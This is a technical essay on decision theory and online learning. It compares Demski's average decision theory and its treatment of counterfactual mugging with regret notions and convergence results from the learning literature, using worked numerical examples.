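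According to Demski, these functions correspond to different states of knowledge. An inductor that hasn't yet worked out the forecast can expect it to vary with the policy, as in F. An inductor that already knows the forecast treats it as a constant, as in G. In Omega's game, paying is worth $4,950 to an inductor that doesn't know the digit and −$100 to one that knows the digit is even. An agent passes through a series of such functions as it thinks for longer. Demski holds that none of them is the single correct one, although some have most of the properties people want from a counterfactual.

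On this view, an agent only ever has conditional expectations, and its remaining choice is how early to take them. Demski also came to think that new definitions of "counterfactual" were a way of cheating, because the word is so flexible that a theorist can build in whatever the agent ought to conclude and hope to find a formal definition later. This criticism applies to LC, which he had assumed earlier the same year.

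Claims about what another strategy would have earned need not be arbitrary. If a problem repeats, the agent can try the other strategy for a while and see what it earns. Researchers in online learning, who study agents that choose repeatedly and learn from the results, have worked out when such a trial is informative.

### External regret and policy regret

For example, an agent might play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

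An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, a total of 104 after 100 rounds. We can work out what cooperating would have earned in two ways. If we keep the opponent's recorded moves, one cooperation followed by 99 defections, the total is 3. If we let the opponent react, it cooperates throughout and the total is 300.

| The agent's play for 100 rounds | Earned | Opposite play against the recorded moves | Opposite play if the opponent reacts |
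|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 3 | 300 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 | 104 |

External regret is calculated with the opponent's recorded moves held fixed, so constant defection appears ideal and the cooperator has a regret of 2 per round. Policy regret accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to different moves. The cooperator's policy regret is zero, while the defector's is 2n − 4 after n rounds, which approaches 2 per round as n grows.

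Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced the term policy regret and gave general definitions. They write each round's payoff as a function u_t of everything the agent has done so far. If the agent's actions are x_1, x_2, …, then its regrets over T rounds towards always taking action y are

external regret = Σ [u_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y) − u_t(x_1, …, x_t)]

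policy regret = Σ [u_t(y, …, y) − u_t(x_1, …, x_t)]

where both sums run over t = 1 to T. (Arora and colleagues use losses instead of payoffs, which only reverses the signs.) External regret describes a strange situation in which the environment responds to the agent's original actions while the agent secretly takes others. An agent can even keep it low by cheating. If some action makes the environment punish every action in the next round, the agent can repeat that action forever. It does terribly, but so does everything it is compared with.

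If the environment doesn't react, the two definitions agree. This would be true in Omega's game if each "action" were a whole strategy and Omega judged each round by the strategy the agent used in that round.

Demski's supposition A := B changes the agent's output in every round and lets the environment react, so Ū_n(B) − Ū_n is the agent's average policy regret towards B. His convergence theorem therefore guarantees that this average regret ends up no higher than ε for any strategy on the list. Learning theorists can define this quantity without an equivalent of LC, because u_t already takes each of the agent's actions as an argument. They assume that the problem has a functional form but not that the agent knows it, and they ask how well the agent can do when it sees only its own payoffs.

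### When no learner can succeed

Arora and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every learning algorithm faces some environment in which its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Let y be an action that the algorithm has some chance of taking in round 1. If the agent takes y in that round, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, and otherwise it loses nothing. With two actions, y can be one that the algorithm takes first with probability at least one half, so the expected loss over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/2. Always taking the other action would have lost nothing. External regret is zero here, because after the first round all actions do equally well.

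Tail-dependence, the condition in Demski's theorem, rules this environment out. Two strategies that differ only in round 1 would have different limiting averages.

An adversary can make a particular algorithm do badly by predicting its behaviour. EXP3, for example, is a standard algorithm that chooses each option with a probability calculated from past results. Suppose an adversary runs the same calculation and sets the loss from each option equal to the probability that EXP3 gives that option. Arora and colleagues note that EXP3 then drifts towards equal probabilities and, with two options, loses about one half per round. An agent that always took the same option would lose very little on average, because the adversary's copy of EXP3 would come to give that option a low probability, and therefore a low loss.

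De Farias and Megiddo give an example based on matching pennies in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. Each player picks heads or tails, and the agent wins if the choices differ. The opponent plays at random for the first s rounds. If the agent's choices in those rounds match a secret string, the opponent plays tails forever, and the agent can win every later round by playing heads. Otherwise the opponent keeps playing at random. One of the agent's available strategies begins with the right string, but the agent cannot learn which one. If s is 20, a random guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the string, and the agent gets only one try.

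### Long trials of whole strategies

De Farias and Megiddo then ask what an agent can achieve against a more forgiving opponent. Their Strategic Experts Algorithm has a finite list of strategies, which they call experts, and works in phases. In phase i, the agent does the following:

1. With probability 1/i it picks a strategy at random. Otherwise it picks the one with the highest average payoff so far.
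2. It follows that strategy for N rounds, where N is the number of times it has now picked it.
3. It updates the strategy's average over all the rounds in which it has followed it.

The trials of each strategy therefore get longer, which matters against tit-for-tat because short trials favour defection. Suppose the agent alternated between trials of "always cooperate" and "always defect". A trial of defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. A trial of cooperation earns 0 in the first round, because tit-for-tat is still punishing the last defection, and 3 in each later round. After three trials of each, defection averages 3 and cooperation 1.5. The averages are equal after six trials of each, and after seven, cooperation leads by 2.25 to 2. In the long run cooperation averages 3 and defection 1, which are the figures used in policy regret.

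De Farias and Megiddo prove that, with probability 1, the agent's long-run average is at least as high as that of the best strategy on the list if the opponent is "flexible". An opponent is flexible towards a strategy if the average payoff from following it for s rounds approaches a fixed value μ, whatever happened beforehand. The expected gap between that average and μ must be at most c/s^τ, for some constants c and τ > 1/4. Tit-for-tat is flexible, because the past affects only the first round of a trial and the gap is at most 4/s. An opponent that defects forever after a single defection is not flexible. Against an inflexible opponent, the agent still does at least as well in the long run as each strategy did in the rounds when the agent followed it, but this may be much less than the strategy could have earned if the agent had followed it from the start.

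*Combining expert advice in reactive environments* (De Farias and Megiddo, 2006) presents a family of such algorithms. According to Arora and colleagues, its analysis also assumes that the agent can learn an action's true value at any point by repeating the action long enough.

Long trials might also help with Garrabrant's self-prediction problem. If the agent tries "always take 5" for a thousand rounds and its inductor can follow the schedule, the inductor should come to predict every choice after the trial begins. The trial would then average nearly 0.105, while an equally long trial of "always take 10" would average about 0.010. An agent that compared these averages would learn to take the 5, unlike one that tries single actions at random. But De Farias and Megiddo's theorem does not prove this, because flexibility requires payoffs to settle at a definite rate, and a logical inductor's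 guarantees do not specify one.

### The price of a bounded memory

Arora and colleagues do give rates, but they need the stronger assumption that the environment has bounded memory. An environment has memory m if each payoff depends only on the agent's current action and the m actions before it. Tit-for-tat has memory 1.

Their method, mini-batching, turns an ordinary learning algorithm into one with low policy regret. It divides the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m. The algorithm chooses an action for the whole batch, and at the end it receives the batch's average loss as though it were the result of a single round. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

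τ · R(T/τ) + T · m/τ + τ

The first term is the original algorithm's regret over T/τ batches, multiplied by the batch length. The second accounts for the first m rounds of each batch, when the environment may still be reacting to the previous batch. The last covers any rounds left over after the final full batch. Longer batches increase the first term and reduce the second.

EXP3 with k options has regret of at most √(7Jk log k) over J rounds, so the best batch length grows in proportion to T^(1/3). Policy regret over T rounds is then at most (m + 1)(7k log k)^(1/3) T^(2/3), plus smaller terms. This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round tends to zero.

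An agent playing a million rounds against tit-for-tat with the payoffs above would use batches of about 47 rounds, and its average regret is guaranteed to be at most about 0.21 per round. After only a thousand rounds, the bound is about 2.2. An agent that always defects loses only 2 per round, so the guarantee doesn't yet show that the agent has learned anything.

Arora and colleagues didn't know whether a better method could improve on the power of two thirds. Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres later showed that, apart from logarithmic factors, none can. They studied an environment with losses fixed in advance, in which the agent also incurs an extra loss whenever it changes its action. This environment has a memory of 1. An agent that never changes its action avoids the extra loss, so the learning agent's total shortfall against it is a policy regret.

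Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the exact rate for this case. With K options and a cost of 1 for each switch, the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee is, up to constant factors,

K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + T/K)

or T itself if that is smaller. The best earlier algorithms lacked the logarithm in the denominator. With two options and a million rounds, the denominator is about 5.6, although the unknown constants mean that the practical gain could be quite different.

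The result answers another question left open in 2012, at least for switching costs, by showing that playing one action throughout each batch is not optimal. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times at random points within a batch. A simplified version uses one action for half the batch and another for the other half, and compares losses just before and just after the switch. Changes that affect both actions alike have little time to distort this comparison. Because the switching point is random, the expected difference equals the true difference between the actions over the whole batch. Gan's estimate gives extra weight to the rounds closest to the switch.

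Randomness works well here because the losses are fixed in advance, so an option would have lost the same amount whenever the agent tried it. Gan's improved upper bound does not cover environments that react in other ways. The lower bound still applies to bounded memory in general, since switching costs are one example of bounded memory. For that wider class, a logarithmic gap remains between the lower bound and what mini-batching achieves.

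### Regrets that conflict

An agent can't always keep both its policy regret and its external regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which an agent that took the same action in the last two rounds gets ½ for repeating it and 1 for switching. If its last two actions differed, it gets 0 whatever it does. An agent that always repeats itself earns ½ per round and has no policy regret. Its external regret is ½ per round, because with its past actions held fixed, a different action would have earned 1 in every round.

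They conclude from this example that any sequence of actions with low external regret has high policy regret. This is not quite right with these exact payoffs. An agent that repeats the cycle a, a, b, b soon earns 1 and 0 in alternate rounds, so it also averages ½, and neither "always a" nor "always b" does better against its record.

The example works if repeating an action yields 0.6. A round that yields 1 is always followed by a round that yields 0, so an agent averages less than 0.6 and has policy regret unless the share of rounds in which it changes action shrinks to zero. An agent that hardly ever changes action has an external regret of at least about 0.2 per round.

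The conflict disappears in games between two learners whose behaviour changes gradually, as it does under EXP3. Changing the agent's last few actions would hardly affect what such an opponent does next. Arora and colleagues use this to show that both players have low policy regret if they have low external regret. But low policy regret does not guarantee a good outcome. Two such learners can both end up defecting in a prisoner's dilemma and still have low policy regret, because a short spell of cooperation would have brought almost no cooperation in return. Tit-for-tat is different because a single action completely changes its next move.

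### Checking a counterfactual against outcomes

These results suggest how to test a theory of counterfactuals when a problem repeats. The agent uses the theory to predict the average that strategy B would earn, then follows B for a long stretch and compares the result with the prediction. If early choices stop mattering, as they do against a flexible opponent, a correct theory's prediction should be close to what the agent earns. A method that could compute predictions that regularly passed this test would do much to settle the dispute. LC is supposed to compute them, but nobody has built it, and testing them takes many rounds for each strategy.

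Such a test would have exposed the imaginary error in which LC assigns $6,000 per round to "refuse", because an agent that refuses soon finds that it earns nothing. The agent also has to try strategies that it expects to be worse. If LC assigned −$50 per round to "pay", an agent that tested only the strategy it was using would keep refusing and never discover the error, just as the agent in the five-and-ten problem never learns what the 10 is worth.

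A trial can also distinguish two functional forms that agree about the agent's present behaviour. If the agent normally takes the 10 in the self-prediction problem, F gives "always take 5" a value of 0.105 and G gives it about 0.005. A long trial favours F, provided the inductor learns to predict the trial.

In Omega's game, a trial may not settle what the agent should do. If the agent tries "pay" on a long run of digits, it averages about $4,950 per round. If it counts only rounds with an even digit, it averages −$100. Both figures are correct, and which one should guide the agent depends on which rounds it counts as the same problem.

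## Which sequence a decision belongs to

Omega asks an agent for $100 because the second decimal of pi is 4. This is round 2 of a game played on successive decimals, but round 1 of a game played only on the decimals that are even digits (4, 2, 6 and so on). The same program computes the payoff in both games, and the agent sees the same thing, yet an agent using average decision theory learns to pay in the first game and refuse in the second. Demski considered this a big limitation of the theory when he proposed it.

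### The share of rounds in which Omega asks

Suppose that Omega asks for money in a share w of the rounds. "Refuse" averages zero, and "pay" averages

10,000(1 − w) − 100w = 10,000 − 10,100w

Paying is therefore better if w is below 100/101, or about 99.01 per cent. At that point there are 100 even digits for every odd one, so one win of $10,000 exactly covers the 100 losses of $100. If every digit is even, paying averages −$100.

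Because of the margin ε, the agent's choice near this threshold depends on its starting strategy. Once w has settled, a refusing agent starts paying only if w is below (10,000 − ε)/10,100, and a paying agent starts refusing only if w is above (10,000 + ε)/10,100. With a margin of $1, these limits are 99.00 and 99.02 per cent, and between them the agent keeps its current strategy. With a margin of $100, the upper limit is 100 per cent, so an agent that started out paying would keep paying even if every digit were even. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, because the agent loses no more than ε per round compared with the best strategy.

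Whoever orders the sequence can give w almost any value without omitting any rounds. For example, they could list the rounds of the game on all the decimals as 200 even digits, then one odd digit, then the next 200 even digits, and so on. Assuming pi has infinitely many even and odd digits, every round still appears exactly once, but w is now 200/201, paying averages about −$50, and the agent refuses. Demski does not treat n as a date, so nothing in the theory makes another order more correct, even though this one looks contrived.

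Demski noted that the refusal makes sense if the sequence contains only even digits, because such a sequence describes an Omega that goes through the procedure only when it will make money, and nobody should pay such an Omega. This suggests choosing the sequence according to how Omega picked the digit. In the version given in *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, Omega explains that it did not know the parity of the trillionth digit when it committed to asking for $10 if the digit was even and paying $100 if it was odd. The sequence should then include both even and odd digits, because Omega could have ended up with either. At these stakes, paying is better if w is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If Omega had searched for an even digit before making the offer, the sequence would include only even digits.

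This is probably the best guide available, and it fits the finding in *Understanding Trust* that an updateless agent with a good prior should ignore exactly the information that Omega ignores. But average decision theory gives the agent no way to use this guide, because the program for a round specifies which digit Omega used but not why. Whoever defines the sequence has to know how Omega chooses the digit and build that into the sequence before the agent starts.

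### Comparing the sequence with a prior

Updateless decision theory also needs a prior supplied from outside. Demski thought that the sequence plays a similar role, since both determine which possibilities the agent prepares for. He suspected that his unease came mainly from being used to arbitrary priors but not to arbitrary sequences.

For a single choice in Omega's game, an updateless agent whose prior gives probability w to an even digit calculates the expected value of paying as 10,000 − 10,100w, exactly the same formula as before. The same question also arises of where w comes from. Demski points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that in the usual story, Omega announces that the coin has landed tails, and somebody has to turn this into a prior with even odds before the theory can recommend anything. A more literal reader could give tails a probability of 1, and the agent would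 then refuse to pay.

The comparison fails in Demski's example of an Omega that returns every week with the same digit. An updateless agent pays forever, but if the digit is even, an agent using average decision theory soon refuses, because paying has lost $100 in every round. The agents differ because a prior can give weight to a case that never occurs in the sequence, which the average leaves out. Demski suspects that many readers would come to prefer refusing in this example.

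An agent can also be unsure which prior to use. Demski imagines an AI that should act on human beliefs. Its designers have narrowed these down to two candidate priors but can't tell which is right. If acting on an even mixture of the two would lead to catastrophe, the designers would want the AI to find out which is correct. Average decision theory has no equivalent of this, because the agent has no doubts about its sequence and nothing it observes can change that sequence.

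By 2019 Demski had come to see the sequence as a kind of cheating, a criticism he credited to Jack Gallagher. Under Gallagher's criterion, a theorist may treat a problem as part of a sequence to prove things about an agent, but the agent must choose without being given the sequence. The hard part of Omega's game is deciding how much weight to give even and odd digits. An agent using average decision theory gets these weights from its sequence, so the person who wrote the sequence has already made that decision.

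### Broader sequences

When nothing favours one sequence over another, Demski recommended choosing the broader one, as he would with priors. By that rule, one would choose all the digits over the even digits. The rule doesn't help choose between the two orderings of pi's decimals, because they contain the same rounds.

A drawback of a broader sequence is that each kind of problem counts for less in the average. Suppose Omega's game, with equally many even and odd digits, makes up a share s of a longer sequence, and the other problems have nothing to do with paying Omega. "Pay" then leads "refuse" by only $4,950 × s per round. With a margin of $1, an agent that starts with "refuse" will switch in the long run only if Omega's game fills more than about 0.02 per cent of the rounds. If Omega appears only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the game's share shrinks to zero, and the agent can refuse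 forever without lowering its long-run average.

A universal sequence, one that suited every problem, would therefore have to give each kind of problem a lasting share of the rounds. This is possible even with infinitely many kinds, since the first could fill half the rounds, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. With a margin of $1, Omega's game would have to be among the first twelve kinds for the agent to be sure of learning to pay. These shares amount to a prior over kinds of problem, and somebody would still have to decide the ratio of even to odd digits within Omega's game.

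Solomonoff's prior, the best-known attempt at a universal prior, gives some weight to every computable hypothesis and more to those with shorter programs. The weights depend on the choice of programming language, but an agent that predicts with them can recover from a poor choice as evidence comes in. But evidence can't correct a poor choice of w, because average decision theory takes the frequencies in the sequence as given. Demski thought it would be nice to have a universal problem sequence but did not expect anyone to find one soon.

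### Doing well on several sequences at once

Demski also considered asking for good behaviour on many sequences at once. This is easy if the sequences have no problems in common and the payoffs in one do not depend on choices in another. For example, an agent could face Omega's game on the digits of pi and a separate sequence of Newcomb problems. It would check which sequence each problem belonged to and apply the rule to each sequence separately.

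The agent cannot do nearly as well as possible on both the even digits and the full set of digits. Suppose again that it can only pay or refuse, without checking the digit. It would have to refuse in almost all the even-digit rounds to meet that standard on the even digits, but pay in almost all rounds to meet it on the full set. Demski concluded that a joint guarantee seems possible if none of the sequences is a subsequence of another, which he considered a very limiting condition.

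However, two sequences can conflict even if neither contains the other. For example, a sequence could alternate the even rounds of Omega's game with unrelated problems. The game on all the digits doesn't include the unrelated problems, and the new sequence doesn't include the odd digits. Both include the even digits, but they require opposite answers there.

A sequence can also contain another without any conflict. Suppose the smaller sequence consists of the even digits at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent can refuse at all of those positions and pay everywhere else. This affects only 20 of the first million rounds and loses at most $10,000 in each, so the agent's average over those million rounds falls by at most 20 cents, and the loss shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. If the rounds are independent, a conflict arises only when the problems common to both sequences remain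 a significant fraction of each, and different outputs on those problems would maximize the two averages.

### Guarantees for every recognisable set of rounds

In bounded inductive rationality, the agent doesn't need to be given a sequence of comparable problems. A hypothesis can make a promise in some rounds and promise 0 in the rest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent gains nothing by testing a hypothesis in rounds where it promises 0, because such tests cannot worsen its record. For example, a hypothesis could recommend a safe option worth 0.5 in every seventh round, promise 0.5 in those rounds, and promise 0 in all others. Because the option always yields 0.5, the agent's own estimate must be at least 0.5 in all but finitely many of those rounds. The same reasoning applies to every set of rounds that an efficient program can pick out, including nested sets.

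These guarantees concern the agent's estimates. The definition rules out overestimation only on average over all rounds, so it does not quite ensure that the agent earns 0.5 in every seventh round. A surplus in other rounds could offset a shortfall in those rounds.

The hypothesis that makes such an agent refuse Omega covers only the even rounds. Omega's request identifies those rounds, so the hypothesis doesn't need to compute any digits. Oesterheld and colleagues' definition of a random sequence takes account of any information that comes with the options. Their example is an option that states that the trillionth digit of pi is 2. Omega's request provides the same kind of information. An agent that has to bet in advance may be unable to predict the digits, but whenever Omega asks, the digit is even and paying loses $100.

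The theory therefore answers the complaint that somebody has to choose a sequence, but under it the agent again refuses to pay on even digits. Any strategy for the even rounds has to do well in those rounds alone, without counting what Omega pays on odd digits. An agent that weighs losses in some rounds against gains in others needs to know which rounds to add together.

The same question arises for agents that follow the law of effect and judge rules only by their average payoffs. To avoid bias, such an agent would have to test its rules on problems that are alike in all relevant respects, and Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which respects those are.

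### Can a problem stand on its own?

Finnveden (2019) warned in *Formalising decision theory is hard* that agreeing on the right answers to toy problems is only a start, because no formal theory yet produces all of them. In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy argued that the whole approach was confused. Decision theorists usually assume a model of the world and then ask which action is best. But "realistic agents have to learn everything they know", and she thought a type of model means little without a method for learning models of that type.

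In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the agent is assumed to know that Omega can predict its choice. Kosoy argued that an agent would normally have to learn this from a series of encounters, and that any reinforcement learner would then end up taking one box because doing so earns more money. Bell and colleagues later showed that whether a learner ends up one-boxing depends on the predictor. Kosoy noted in the thread that a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities is harder to learn about.

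Her approach works well in XOR blackmail. With the figures used earlier, one hypothesis is that the $1 million disaster has a 1 per cent chance whatever the agent does. If so, an agent that refuses to pay can count on an average loss of no more than $10,000. Another hypothesis is that paying prevents the disaster. This fits everything the agent will ever see, because an agent that would pay gets the letter only when there is no disaster. But this second hypothesis guarantees nothing better than a loss of $1 million, since the agent can't be sure that a letter will arrive. An agent that compares what each hypothesis guarantees therefore learns to refuse, without needing a theory of counterfactuals.

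Kosoy thought counterfactual mugging was different because Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has not arisen, and she did not see how any agent could learn this from experience. She suggested letting the agent make commitments that expire after a finite time, so that it could check how Omega responds to them. But she was not convinced that counterfactual mugging is a fair problem, meaning one that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve.

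Demski agreed that a theory of decisions has to include learning. He worried that an agent would make foolish commitments before it knew enough, and he wanted it to do well without meeting the same problem many times. For example, an agent that has learned the rules of chess should be able to become good at the game by getting its repetitions from imaginary games it reasons through, without a designer arranging thousands of real ones.

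He sketched how this might work. The agent receives a program that computes its payoff and contains both the predictor and the agent itself. It spends the first part of its thinking time on smaller, randomly sampled problems of the same kind, trying only to maximise its score on each one. It could still discover that deciding early raises its score when a predictor is present, and then apply this to a real problem it meets only once.

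This might matter when an agent faces the last Newcomb problem it expects to see. If the agent takes one box only to influence later predictions, it no longer has a reason to. A predictor can foresee this and leave the box empty. If the agent knows in advance which round will be the last, the same reasoning can apply to many earlier rounds too. An agent that had learned from its imaginary cases to be predictable would still get the million.

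Kosoy asked how the agent would know that the predictor gets its first forecast right. The agent would have to learn this too, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another, which again requires a sequence. She also doubted that an agent should care about very weak predictors. She half-seriously described a "predictor" that is one line of code that always defects, with a comment that it does so only because it knows the agent will defect. Later in the thread, though, she found deciding early fairly reasonable and described how a learner could discover it: the learner might find that the predictor cooperates whenever the learner both cooperates and avoids running programs that take too much computation for the predictor to simulate.

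An agent that practises on imaginary cases still has to choose which sequence to use. An agent preparing for a request about the trillionth digit of pi could practise on the first thousand. If it samples all of these digits, it finds that agents who pay do well. If it samples only the digits on which Omega asks, it finds that agents who pay lose $100 every time. Demski recognised that the agent would have to work out which imaginary cases are relevant. Imaginary practice still improves on average decision theory, because the agent can use what it has learned about how Omega picks its digits.

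Both later shifted their positions. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism basically solves counterfactual mugging as well as Newcomb's problem, a stronger claim than she had made in 2019. If the problem uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent still needs a hypothesis that treats the digits like coin tosses. Demski came closer to her view of learning. He writes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that the claim that updateless decision theory solves problems such as counterfactual mugging tacitly assumes learning, because a realistic agent first has to find out which problem it faces.

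Kosoy has since outlined a learner that trains on thought experiments in a simulator before it acts in the world, which resembles what Demski wanted in 2019. She expects the learner to refuse if Omega keeps using the same logical coin and to pay if Omega uses a new one each time, but she has left the exact definition of "new" for later work.

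## What the convergence guarantees require and what they leave out

Omega's game on random digits is an easy case for average decision theory, because the averages of "pay" and "refuse" soon settle at values that are far apart. Demski's convergence theorem covers any sequence for which the margin ε is fixed and greater than zero, the list of strategies is finite, every strategy's running average has a limit, and the sequence is tail-dependent, so that no finite number of early outputs affects the long-run average. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may earn nothing forever while a strategy on its list does well.

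### A margin that shrinks

An agent with no margin always follows the current leader, a rule learning theorists call follow-the-leader. The rule fails in the earlier example, where strategies B and C take turns yielding utility, because the agent always switches one round too late. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (Hutter and Poland, 2005) uses the same example, stated in losses, to explain why the rule needs repair. A fixed margin ends the switching but can leave the agent worse off by up to ε per round forever, so letting the margin shrink over time would be natural.

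The guarantee can fail if the margin shrinks over time, for example if it is 1/√n after n rounds. Somebody who knows the agent's rule can work out in advance which strategy it will follow in each round, and can write a table that gives 0 to that strategy and 1 to the other. The table is then fixed, so an agent that followed either strategy throughout would receive the payoffs listed for that strategy. The actual agent receives 0 in every round. It switches as soon as the other strategy's total is more than √n ahead, so the totals stay within about √n of each other and both strategies' averages tend to ½. By round 1,000,000, each average is within about 0.0005 of ½. This example meets all of the theorem's conditions except the fixed margin.

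### Averages that never settle

With a fixed margin of 0.05, the same kind of table violates a different condition. The agent stays with B or C until the other option's average is more than 0.05 ahead, then switches. A lead takes longer to reverse as the rounds accumulate, so each switch comes about 10.5 per cent later than the last, for example at rounds 1,000, 1,105 and 1,222. The two averages keep moving between about 0.475 and 0.525 without ever converging, and the agent again earns nothing.

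This example narrowly fails the proof's condition that each average eventually stay less than ε/2 from some fixed number. Here that means less than 0.025 from one half, and the averages in the table exceed that distance by an amount that shrinks to zero. If they stayed below it, the agent would eventually stop switching. So when the rounds are independent, the averages don't need exact limits, as long as each one settles into a band narrower than ε.

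Averages can also fail to settle when nobody is working against the agent. Suppose strategy J pays $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing in between, while strategy C pays $1.50 every round. J's average rises to about $2 at each payment and falls to $1 just before the next. An agent that starts with C and has a margin of 10 cents switches to J just after a payment, when J's average is highest. It switches back to C when J's average falls below $1.40, which happens before J pays again, so it misses every payment. In the long run the agent's average moves between $0.60 and about $0.86, although J's average is never below $1 and C's is always $1.50.

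### Hannan's rule

For any deterministic rule choosing between two actions, a payoff table can give 0 to the chosen action and 1 to the other in every round. The agent then earns nothing, while the better action averages at least ½ per round because the two payoffs always sum to 1. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) concludes that an agent needs randomness to do well against arbitrary payoffs. However, follow-the-leader is optimal if each action's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is roughly how the digits of pi appear to behave.

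In 1957 the statistician James Hannan published a remedy in which the agent adds a random amount to each strategy's total before picking the leader. In the example of B and C, the strategy that does better in the next round always trails by ½. If the random amounts come from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, the agent picks the trailing strategy 47.6 per cent of the time, so it averages about 0.476 instead of 0. If the noise grows in proportion to √n, the agent's average tends to ½. A strategy that is better by a fixed amount per round builds up a lead proportional to n, which eventually becomes much larger than the noise. In *Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation* (2013), Devroye, Lugosi and Neu get noise of about this size by adding a new random step to each total in every round.

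Hutter and Poland prove that the expected shortfall of such a rule is at most on the order of √(kL), where L is the total loss of the best strategy and k is the natural logarithm of the number of strategies. With two strategies, a million rounds and losses of at most 1 per round, this bound is, ignoring a constant factor, at most about 830 in total, or less than 0.001 per round. The result does not depend on a margin or on limiting averages.

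The theorem requires random numbers that nobody can predict. In Hutter and Poland's setting, an adversary may know the agent's algorithm and all past losses, but not the random draws. If the adversary fixes all the losses in advance, the agent can draw its noise once, at the beginning. If the adversary can see the agent's past choices, those choices gradually reveal the noise, so the agent has to draw new noise each round. A program that uses pseudo-random numbers has no protection against a predictor that can run the same program. The theorem also requires bounded payoffs, as *Online Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses Using the Follow Perturbed Leader* (2010) notes, so it doesn't cover strategy J. It limits only external regret, not policy regret.

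### An endless list of strategies

Requiring a finite list protects the agent from strategies whose high average so far won't last. Suppose instead that the list is infinite. It contains C, which always earns ½, and for every m a strategy B_m that earns 1 in each of the first m rounds and 0 afterwards. C is the best strategy because every B_m has a limiting average of 0, but after any number of rounds some B_m still has an average of 1.

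After round 100, strategy B_100 and all higher-numbered B strategies have perfect records. An agent that breaks ties in favour of the lowest number picks B_100, which earns nothing from round 101 on. With a margin of 0.05, the agent abandons it after round 106 and picks B_106, which has just earned its last payoff. This continues forever, and the agent never tries C. Demski's proof requires a round after which every average has nearly settled, but there is no such round here because B_m doesn't begin to fail until round m + 1.

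Hutter and Poland's rule can handle infinite lists. It adds a penalty to each strategy's losses that grows slowly with the strategy's position on the list. In the bound √(kL) for a given strategy, k is then that strategy's penalty. The proof for infinite lists uses a hierarchical version of the rule. In the example above, the noise spreads the agent's choices over many strategies with perfect records, and nearly all of them keep those records in the next round. A randomised rule therefore needs neither a margin nor a finite list, but only if payoffs are bounded, the rounds are independent and nobody can predict the noise.

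### How long the agent can take to switch

Even when every condition holds, the agent can be very slow. Suppose B pays 1 in each of the first 1,000 rounds and 0 afterwards, and C does the reverse. After n rounds, where n is above 1,000, B has earned 1,000 and C has earned n − 1,000. An agent that starts with B and has a margin of 0.05 switches when

(n − 1,000) − 1,000 > 0.05n

which first happens at n = 2,106. By then it has earned nothing for 1,106 rounds, and its own average doesn't reach 0.95 until about round 22,000. If B had paid for a million rounds before failing, the agent would have switched after about 2.1 million. The theorem's conditions allow B to keep paying for any finite time, so no bound on the delay follows from them. An agent that relies on a logical inductor's estimates must also wait for those to converge.

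The agent can still be quick in a particular problem. In Omega's game with a margin of $1, an agent that starts by refusing switches to paying immediately after the first odd digit, if one appears in the first 99 rounds. If the digits behave like coin tosses, the agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still refusing after ten rounds. The convergence theorem doesn't make this assumption about the digits.

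Convergence speed is also hard to guarantee for agents learning in unknown environments. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) studies agents that act on the most favourable hypothesis they haven't ruled out. For deterministic environments, it bounds the number of steps on which such an agent does much worse than it could, but it leaves similar bounds for random environments to future work. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues say they think definite convergence rates are probably impossible for classes of environments as large as the ones they study.

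### Choices that matter forever

Tail-dependence excludes problems in which an early choice has permanent effects. Suppose the agent goes through a red or a blue door in round 1. The red door pays 1 at once and nothing afterwards, and the blue door pays nothing at once and 1 in every later round. An agent that starts with the policy "red" finds after three rounds that "red" averages 1/3 and "blue" averages 2/3, so it switches. It still earns nothing, because it went through the red door in round 1. Its limiting average is therefore 0, while that of "blue" is 1, even though the agent agrees with "blue" from round 4 onwards.

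The agent makes the same mistake if the door comes later. Suppose red yields 0.6 and blue yields 0.5 in each of the first 999,999 rounds, and the choice in round 1,000,000 fixes the payoff forever, at 0 for red and 1 for blue. The agent selects its strategy using averages through round 999,999, so it chooses red. It may be able to compute what will follow, but its rule doesn't use that information.

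Sometimes the agent could repair the damage but doesn't. Suppose it starts on the bottom rung of a ladder and can climb one rung, descend one rung or collect a payoff, but only the bottom rung pays. Its first strategy climbs one rung in round 1 and then collects forever. "Always collect" has an average of 1 because it would have stayed at the bottom, so the agent switches to it. But the agent is now one rung up, so it keeps collecting nothing when a single step down would fix the problem.

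Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, use an example much like this ladder to separate two conditions for learning. Their agent has no system of counterfactuals and knows only that its environment belongs to a countable class, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Like Demski, they judge an agent by its long-run average.

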